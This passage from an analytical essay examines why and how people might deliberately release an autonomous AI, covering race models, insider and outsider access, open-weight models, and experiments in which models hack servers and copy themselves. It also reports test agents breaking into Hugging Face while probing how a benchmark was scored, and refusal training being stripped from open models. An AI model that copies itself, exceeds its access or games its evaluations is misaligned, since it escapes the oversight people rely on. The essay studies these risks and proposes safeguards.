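She might add that a vote without the AIs is like a vote on slavery in which only slaveholders take part. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone the decision affects. But people would first have to agree that an AI's interests count, which is much of what they disagree about.

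The argument for the curse also depends on the assumption that everyone wants the same thing. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the argument no longer follows if people have fundamentally different values. Someone who wants an AI nanny could misjudge whether people would do well under it, but someone who holds the successor view might correctly predict that people would die out and release the AI anyway.

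Better information about AI makes mistaken releases less likely, but it makes a person who wants a different outcome more likely to favour release. Suppose release is worth −1 by most people's values and +1 by hers. If better research halves everyone's errors in estimating that value, the chance that any given one of the others favours release falls from 16% to about 2%, while the chance that she does rises from 84% to 98%.

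According to the LessWrong post, people who acted alone have mostly done good, such as Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule against acting alone might have done more harm than good in the past. They suggest that people used to defer to authority far too much, in which case the curse may have usefully offset that deference.

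Freeing an AI on principle would differ from Harriet Tubman's rescues, though anyone who did it would probably make the comparison. Tubman knew that the people she rescued were suffering and wanted to leave, and their freedom didn't endanger the whole world. Nobody can say with much confidence that an advanced AI is suffering and wants to leave, or that its freedom wouldn't endanger the world.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks institutions often manage the curse without anyone having to know about it. For example, a chemist who finds a promising drug that may have side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch side effects. He thinks the curse matters most where there is a small chance of enormous harm, where regulation is weak, and where the technology is new. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

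### Speed, secrecy and control

People under competitive pressure tend to hand control to AIs gradually. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies, governments and individuals hand functions over to AIs one at a time. They know this is risky, but the AIs make money and many other things now depend on them. Someone acting on conviction could free an AI in an afternoon, much as Morris released his worm. However, a race can also end with one hasty deployment, and campaigners for AI rights may spend decades trying to change the law.

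One person with enough access might be able to release a fully autonomous AI on principle, whereas a race takes at least two competitors and usually the cooperation of many employees. How many people have that access is a separate question.

Firms in a race advertise what their AIs can do to attract customers, though they may keep quiet about the safety checks they skipped. Regulators can also see which firms are under pressure, but a believer may look like any other engineer. If the release is illegal, she has to hide her plan until she has carried it out. The *Progressive*'s staff were open about what they had done, but nobody could take back the information once people had read the article.

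A firm or an army under competitive pressure gives up only as much control as it must to keep up. A defence minister may want drones that fire without waiting for an order, but surely not drones that choose which side to fight on. If an engineer offered her an off-switch that didn't slow the drones down, she would take it. Someone who thinks an AI should rule, or has a right to be free, might refuse the same switch because it would keep the AI under human control. Releases on principle may therefore be harder to undo than releases under pressure, though they may also be much rarer.

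### Treaties, penalties and arguments

A treaty can remove the minister's reason for going ahead, as long as each country can check that the other is complying. Sometimes a country might not need the treaty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that it can be rational for both sides to pause when the possible harm from an unaligned superintelligence outweighs what they expect to gain from racing.

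Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic about a race that is already under way. In his model, two countries compete to deploy AGI and the winner takes everything. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *D* the cost to each country of a catastrophe, and *π* the probability that the AI is safe. Then

- the country that deploys first expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and
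- the other country expects −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The catastrophe hurts both countries equally, so its harm, *D*, cancels out when a country compares going first with going second. The country therefore goes first whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose *π* is 90%, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. A country in a race deploys the AI if *V* is above about 1.1. Without a rival, nobody deploys the AI if the country holds back, and it loses nothing, so it deploys only if *V* is above about 12.2. If the prize *V* is 5, a country without a rival would not deploy the AI, while a country in a race would deploy it and expect to lose 6.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

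The result depends on each country being sure that if it waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI. A treaty that made this less certain would give each country a reason to consider the catastrophe again when deciding whether to deploy. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would do this, because they don't change the payoffs. But he cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can be stable if countries choose it before the race begins and the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first.

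A treaty against releasing AI gives an AI rights advocate no new reason not to release one, because she wasn't responding to what others were doing. A treaty that stopped everyone from building such an AI would still stop her, because there would be nothing to free.

Tan has two proposals for changing the payoffs. One is to make developers put down a large deposit, which they lose if they deploy an AI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. To match the full harm, the deposit would have to be 2*D*, twice the harm a global catastrophe would do to one country. Tan admits nobody could pay that, but thinks a smaller deposit would still help. The other proposal is to promise the loser a share of the prize. If the loser gets half, nobody gains by going first.

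Profit sharing and deposits don't do much to deter someone acting on principle. A person who thinks the AI is a prisoner won't feel better about that because she gets half the profits, and an employee who copies an AI in secret won't have paid a deposit to lose.

A believer may be easier to dissuade than a government in a race, however. She is acting on a claim about AI or morality, and might stop if she came to think it was false, as Yudkowsky eventually did. The government may already agree that its AI is dangerous, and in Tan's model, making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't delay deployment at all. Arguments about danger also have less effect on someone who is only curious.

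### "Better us than someone worse"

Some AI developers say they have to race because their rivals would be less careful. This is a moral reason, but it applies only if they have rivals. Tan calls this reasoning "benevolent preemption" and cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as people who have justified their work this way.

In Tan's model, a country that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If *D* is 100, and the country thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, this incentive is worth 10. With a deployment cost of 1, the country would deploy an AI that was worth nothing to it, just to keep the rival from deploying one. A worse catastrophe makes this incentive stronger, so the people most afraid of AI may race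 hardest. The incentive would disappear if the rival gave up.

Both sides can think they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. Tan treats this as a form of the unilateralist's curse. The two are similar because whoever most overrates their own safety has the strongest reason to go first. But the curse that Bostrom and colleagues describe doesn't require competition, only several people who could each act alone.

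The physicist Joseph Rotblat is an example of someone whose motive did depend on a rival. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which according to Bostrom et al. set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he came to believe he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

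Other people would release an AI only if they had both a competitive reason and a reason of their own. In the game between the two firms, with the penalty of 1.5, suppose A's founder values release itself at 1 instead of 4. Competition gives her another 1, and the total of 2 outweighs the penalty. If B closed down, she would keep her AI under control, and she would do the same if she stopped believing that AIs should be free. Someone who asked her only about rivals would mistake her for an ordinary competitor, so it is worth asking about her belief as well.

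People may also cite competitive pressure when their real motive is different. An engineer who thinks AIs deserve the future more than humans do could tell her colleagues only that a competitor is about to catch up. They would probably believe her, because that is often true.

### Malice, desperation and overconfidence

A malicious person also doesn't need a rival, because their aim is to hurt people. Malicious people and those who believe in AI rule would react differently to learning that the AI was going to hurt people. Someone who wanted a better government would call off the release, while a malicious person would be delighted. Someone who accepts human extinction for the sake of a worthy successor might also go ahead, but would be sorry if the AI made people suffer for no purpose.

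Desperate people, like James Miller's dying billionaire, may have no opinion about whether AIs should be free. The billionaire already knows the AI is dangerous, and a long prison sentence means little to him, so the best way to stop him may be to find a cure for his disease.

For a country that is losing a war, the equivalent of a cure might be acceptable peace terms. Inspections could make such a country more dangerous. Tan points out that a country may deploy an unsafe AI in self-defence if monitoring shows that its rival is about to win the race. This is one reason he wants to combine inspections with a guaranteed share for the loser.

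Overconfident people think the release is safe. Sotala distinguishes between confidence that an AI is too weak to do much harm and confidence that it has good values. Either kind only removes a reason not to release the AI, so the person must also want something from the release, even if it is just to save time. Overconfidence should be easier to correct than a belief that AI ought to rule, since a test showing that the AI is dangerous should be enough.

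Fully autonomous AI has to be tested before it is released. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England and let them loose. He wasn't competing with anyone. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would provide a touch of home and some hunting. They destroyed large areas of farmland. Evidence of this harm might well have changed Austin's mind, but it came only after he had released the rabbits.

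## Whether people with these motives could act on them

Thomas Austin owned his rabbits, nobody tried to stop him, and the rabbits could live off the land. Somebody who wants to free an AI needs similar luck. Four things have to happen:

1. Somebody wants to release an AI strongly enough to do it.
2. They have access to an AI that is capable enough to matter.
3. Nobody stops them.
4. The AI can keep itself running once it is free.

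The probabilities of the four steps multiply, so the chance that a particular person succeeds may be tiny. The chance that at least one person succeeds can still be much larger if many people have access. Suppose one person in 10,000 would free an AI if they could (an invented figure). If ten people run a laboratory, the chance that at least one of them would do it is about 0.1%. Among 1,000 employees with access to the model, it is about 10%. Among a million outsiders who can run a published model, there would be about 100 such people.

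Having more people try helps much less at the fourth step, because whether a freed AI can keep going depends mostly on the AI. If 100 people release the same weak model, all 100 releases will probably fail for the same reason.

### How common the motive is

Nobody knows how many people would release an AI on principle. Larry Page reportedly welcomed AI successors and Richard Sutton openly does, but having an opinion about the distant future is very different from planning to act on it.

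The clearest example of someone with such an opinion inside a leading laboratory is Michael Druggan, an engineer who left Elon Musk's company xAI in 2025. TechIssuesToday quotes him as saying he left because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". He had associated himself with the "worthy successor" movement, and he replied "Selfish tbh" to a user who wrote that they would prefer their child to live.

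Druggan had also written about a future AI with 10¹⁰⁰ times the moral significance of a human. About 8 × 10⁹ people are alive, so one such AI would matter roughly 10⁹⁰ times as much as all of them combined. Anyone who took that figure literally and decided by multiplying it by the odds would risk everyone's life for a one in 10⁸⁰ chance of creating the AI. But Druggan was arguing in public about a hypothetical being, and there is no report that he tried to release anything.

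The website PUPUWEB reports that Musk's comment on the departure was "Philosophical disagreements". It also repeats, without giving a source, a claim that about 10% of people in AI science think human extinction might be acceptable if a worthier intelligence emerged.

Other people in the laboratories want more caution. Devin Kim, another former xAI engineer, is suing the company (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). He alleges that he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, and that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. These are one side's claims, and two former employees are too few to show how common either attitude is, even at xAI.

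Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, thinks people may be unlikely to design an AI to pursue catastrophic goals, because people generally disfavour catastrophe. This is some reason to expect few dangerous releases by malicious people, but it is less reassuring about people who want an AI nanny or think AIs deserve freedom, because they disfavour catastrophe too and don't expect to cause one.

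### What a laboratory's leaders could do

The leaders of an AI company can order their staff to give an AI money, computing power and wide permissions, and call it a product launch. They don't have to steal anything or hide from their own security team. They could even put the AI in charge of a corporation, as Sotala imagined.

People with these motives would still need engineers to build the system and keep it supplied, and a board or large investors may object to giving away the company's most valuable asset. A leader would probably lose some of this support by announcing that AI should take humanity's place, but might keep it by removing human checks one at a time, each for a plausible business reason.

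Employees are best placed to notice a leader trying to free an AI, but they would have to oppose the person they work for. If Kim's allegations are true, a company can get rid of an employee who objects. The same weakness would matter here, although his case had nothing to do with freeing an AI.

### What one employee could do

An employee acting alone could try to copy a model's weights to a computer outside the company, or loosen the restrictions on an AI agent that already runs on the company's computers.

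Stolen weights are useless without suitable hardware. Even an open model with 122 billion weights needed two data-centre graphics processors in one recent experiment, and the best closed models may well need more. Renting that much computing power isn't hard for a well-paid engineer, but it leaves payment records.

An agent on the company's own computers already has the hardware. An accident in July 2026 gives some idea of how far such an agent could get. AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes this as an attempt to get the solution to a benchmark, but METR, a non-profit that investigated, thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

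The break-in is evidence about capability, because Hugging Face was a real company and not a practice target. It is also some evidence about the third step. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. That took a week even though no employee was trying to hide what had happened. The break-in isn't evidence that anyone has the motive, because nobody at OpenAI chose to free these agents.

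### What an outsider could do

Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with the right hardware can run these "open-weight" models without asking permission. Training such a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, users can cheaply remove the refusals with basic techniques and switch off any monitoring. The developer can't fix a weakness later because it no longer hosts the model.

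The outsider's main handicap is having to use less advanced AI. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Four months may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearer eight months. Tests of hacking ability also give slightly longer lags:

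- AISI put GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, four to seven months behind the best closed models. In earlier internal tests it had found a gap of six to ten months.
- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. In overall ability it was closer to GPT-5.2, from December 2025.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has a newer figure from October 2026, which puts the successor model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

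All of these estimates are under a year. If a closed model became able to survive on its own in January, outsiders might have an equally capable one by the autumn. But they would get it only if a company decided to publish it, and a company that took the danger seriously could withhold it.

AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it spreads to malicious users. Defenders can use those months to prepare, and their preparations would also help against someone who released an AI for idealistic reasons.

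### The argument about open AI

People were already arguing about this in 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI and promised to make its work available to everyone. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether this would empower "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good, and that many AIs working together would probably stop the occasional bad actor. He was more worried about a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else.

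Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* replied with an example about two other doctors. Dr. Good knows that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, so he tests his AI for as long as it takes. Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his work while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on. Openness therefore lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how soon the AI is switched on.

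Someone who frees an AI on principle may not be careless, since she could read every safety test and still think the AI deserves its freedom. But she could download Dr. Good's work as easily as Dr. Amoral could.

Whether Altman's crowd of friendly AIs could stop a harmful one depends on how fast AI improves. If AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in a month, the first release may decide the outcome before the friendly AIs can act. If progress is gradual, Altman has the better argument, and Slate Star Codex accepts that openness makes the most sense in that case. The lag between open and closed models also supports him, because an open model that somebody freed would be several months behind the closed models that companies and governments could use against it. A laboratory leader who freed the newest model wouldn't have that disadvantage.

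The dispute has continued with better evidence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic the article also quotes, calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since Hugging Face employs far more AI engineers than most hospitals do.

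### Whether a freed AI could keep itself running

An AI that nobody looks after has to pay for computers to run on or break into them, and move to others when somebody shuts it down. AISI tests parts of this with a set of tasks called RepliBench. In one task the AI has to pass the identity checks that financial services require, and in another it has to buy computing power from a cloud company.

The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The tasks are simplified, and outside the tests an AI would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. Models were also better at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, than at copying themselves onto new computers and staying there.

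An AI that scores 60% on separate tasks can have a much lower chance of completing all of them. If it had to get through four stages, with an independent 60% chance at each, it would succeed about 13% of the time.

A newer experiment tested several stages together. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gave each AI a single prompt. It had to find a flaw in a website, use it to steal login details, copy a complete AI system onto the website's server and get the copy to answer questions. Models sometimes refused, so the success rate depends on whether refusals count:

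| Model | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open) | 19% | 7% |

Going from 6% to 81% in nine months is a large improvement, but only the Qwen models copied themselves. The researchers didn't have the weights for Claude and GPT, so they had those models install a copy of the larger Qwen model instead.

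In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy attacked the next computer without human help. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped it.

The targets were easy, each with one simple, deliberate flaw and no defences. Min (2026) points out in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* that real networks often have security monitoring. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a 2025 preprint which argued that the ability to copy itself doesn't make an AI dangerous, and that its goals, persistence and access to tools matter far more.

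AI models can attack some real software, though. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, which gave it a large hint about where the flaws were.

An AI can spread only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody shuts it down. When Air and colleagues tested the larger Qwen model in a chain, it succeeded in 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third, leaving out refusals. At 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself. On properly defended networks, the success rate would presumably be much lower, and even 17 noisy attacks would give people plenty of chances to notice.

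Deliberate release makes it easier in some ways for an AI to survive. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI did not yet have evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, but someone who wants to free an AI can tell it to copy itself. They can also open the bank account, pass the identity checks and rent the servers, so the AI doesn't need to hack anything. They or the server company could still switch it off.

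An AI would need far less ability to survive than to take over the world. Baum lists six abilities that might let an AI take over: increasing its own intelligence, planning against opponents, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. A catastrophe would also require dangerous goals. In 2024 he judged that the language models of the time fell well short of what a takeover would require. That judgment is now out of date, at least for hacking, but an AI that can copy itself between badly protected servers has only some of the abilities he lists.

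### Few, poor and easy to stop

People with these motives may be limited by small numbers, a lack of resources or the likelihood of being stopped, but which limits apply depends on who they are. Laboratory leaders are few, but they have enormous resources and hardly anyone above them. Outsiders generally lack resources, but there are a great many of them, and nobody has to approve what they run at home. An employee acting alone is probably the easiest to stop, but may have access to a better model than any outsider.

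The usual reply is that one person may be enough, as with the unilateralist's curse. In the earlier example, there was about a 10% chance that at least one of 1,000 employees with access would try to free the AI. If the company stops nine out of ten attempts, the chance of a release falls to about 1%. With ten such companies, the chance of at least one release is nearly 10%.

But one release is enough only if the AI survives and can do serious harm. Current models' limited ability to do either protects people from outsiders more than the rarity of the motive does. Somebody has probably already set an open model running on its own just to see what happens, as hobbyists did with earlier agents, and no catastrophe has followed. That protection weakens as models improve, even if nobody's opinions about AI change.

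Leaders and employees are a different problem because they could release a model more capable than anything defenders have. The objection applies most strongly to an employee acting alone, if the company has prepared for that.

### Safeguards against a willing insider

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend giving an AI only the permissions it needs for its task, monitoring it closely and preparing emergency plans. These measures are meant for an AI that malfunctions or pursues the wrong goals, but they also help against a person who wants to free an AI, unless that person is the administrator who sets the permissions.

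The simplest precaution is to give fewer people access to the weights. If we again use the invented figure of one willing person in 10,000, cutting access from 1,000 employees to 50 reduces the chance that one of them would release the model from about 10% to 0.5%. A company can also require two people to approve copying the weights or expanding an AI's permissions, much as banks require two signatures on large payments. If the two are chosen independently, both would be willing in only one pair in 100 million. Friends who recruit each other aren't independent, so the company should choose the pairs. It should also keep records that neither approver can alter.

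Firing people for their opinions is a less dependable safeguard. It removes their access, and a company can reasonably decide that someone who welcomes human extinction shouldn't handle its most powerful model. But people knew Druggan's views because he posted them. If engineers learn that people lose their jobs over such posts, those who agree with him may stay and keep their views to themselves.

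None of this restrains a leader, because both of the people approving a release may report to him. Only people he can't fire, such as an independent board, outside auditors or a regulator, can reliably stop him. They also need employees who can tell them what is going on without losing their jobs.

Nobody can take back an open model once its weights are published, so the last chance to stop it is before release. Yet developers now put less emphasis on some of the relevant tests. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer treats autonomous replication as a capability that triggers its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed models, but The Next Web reports that it doesn't so far cover open ones.
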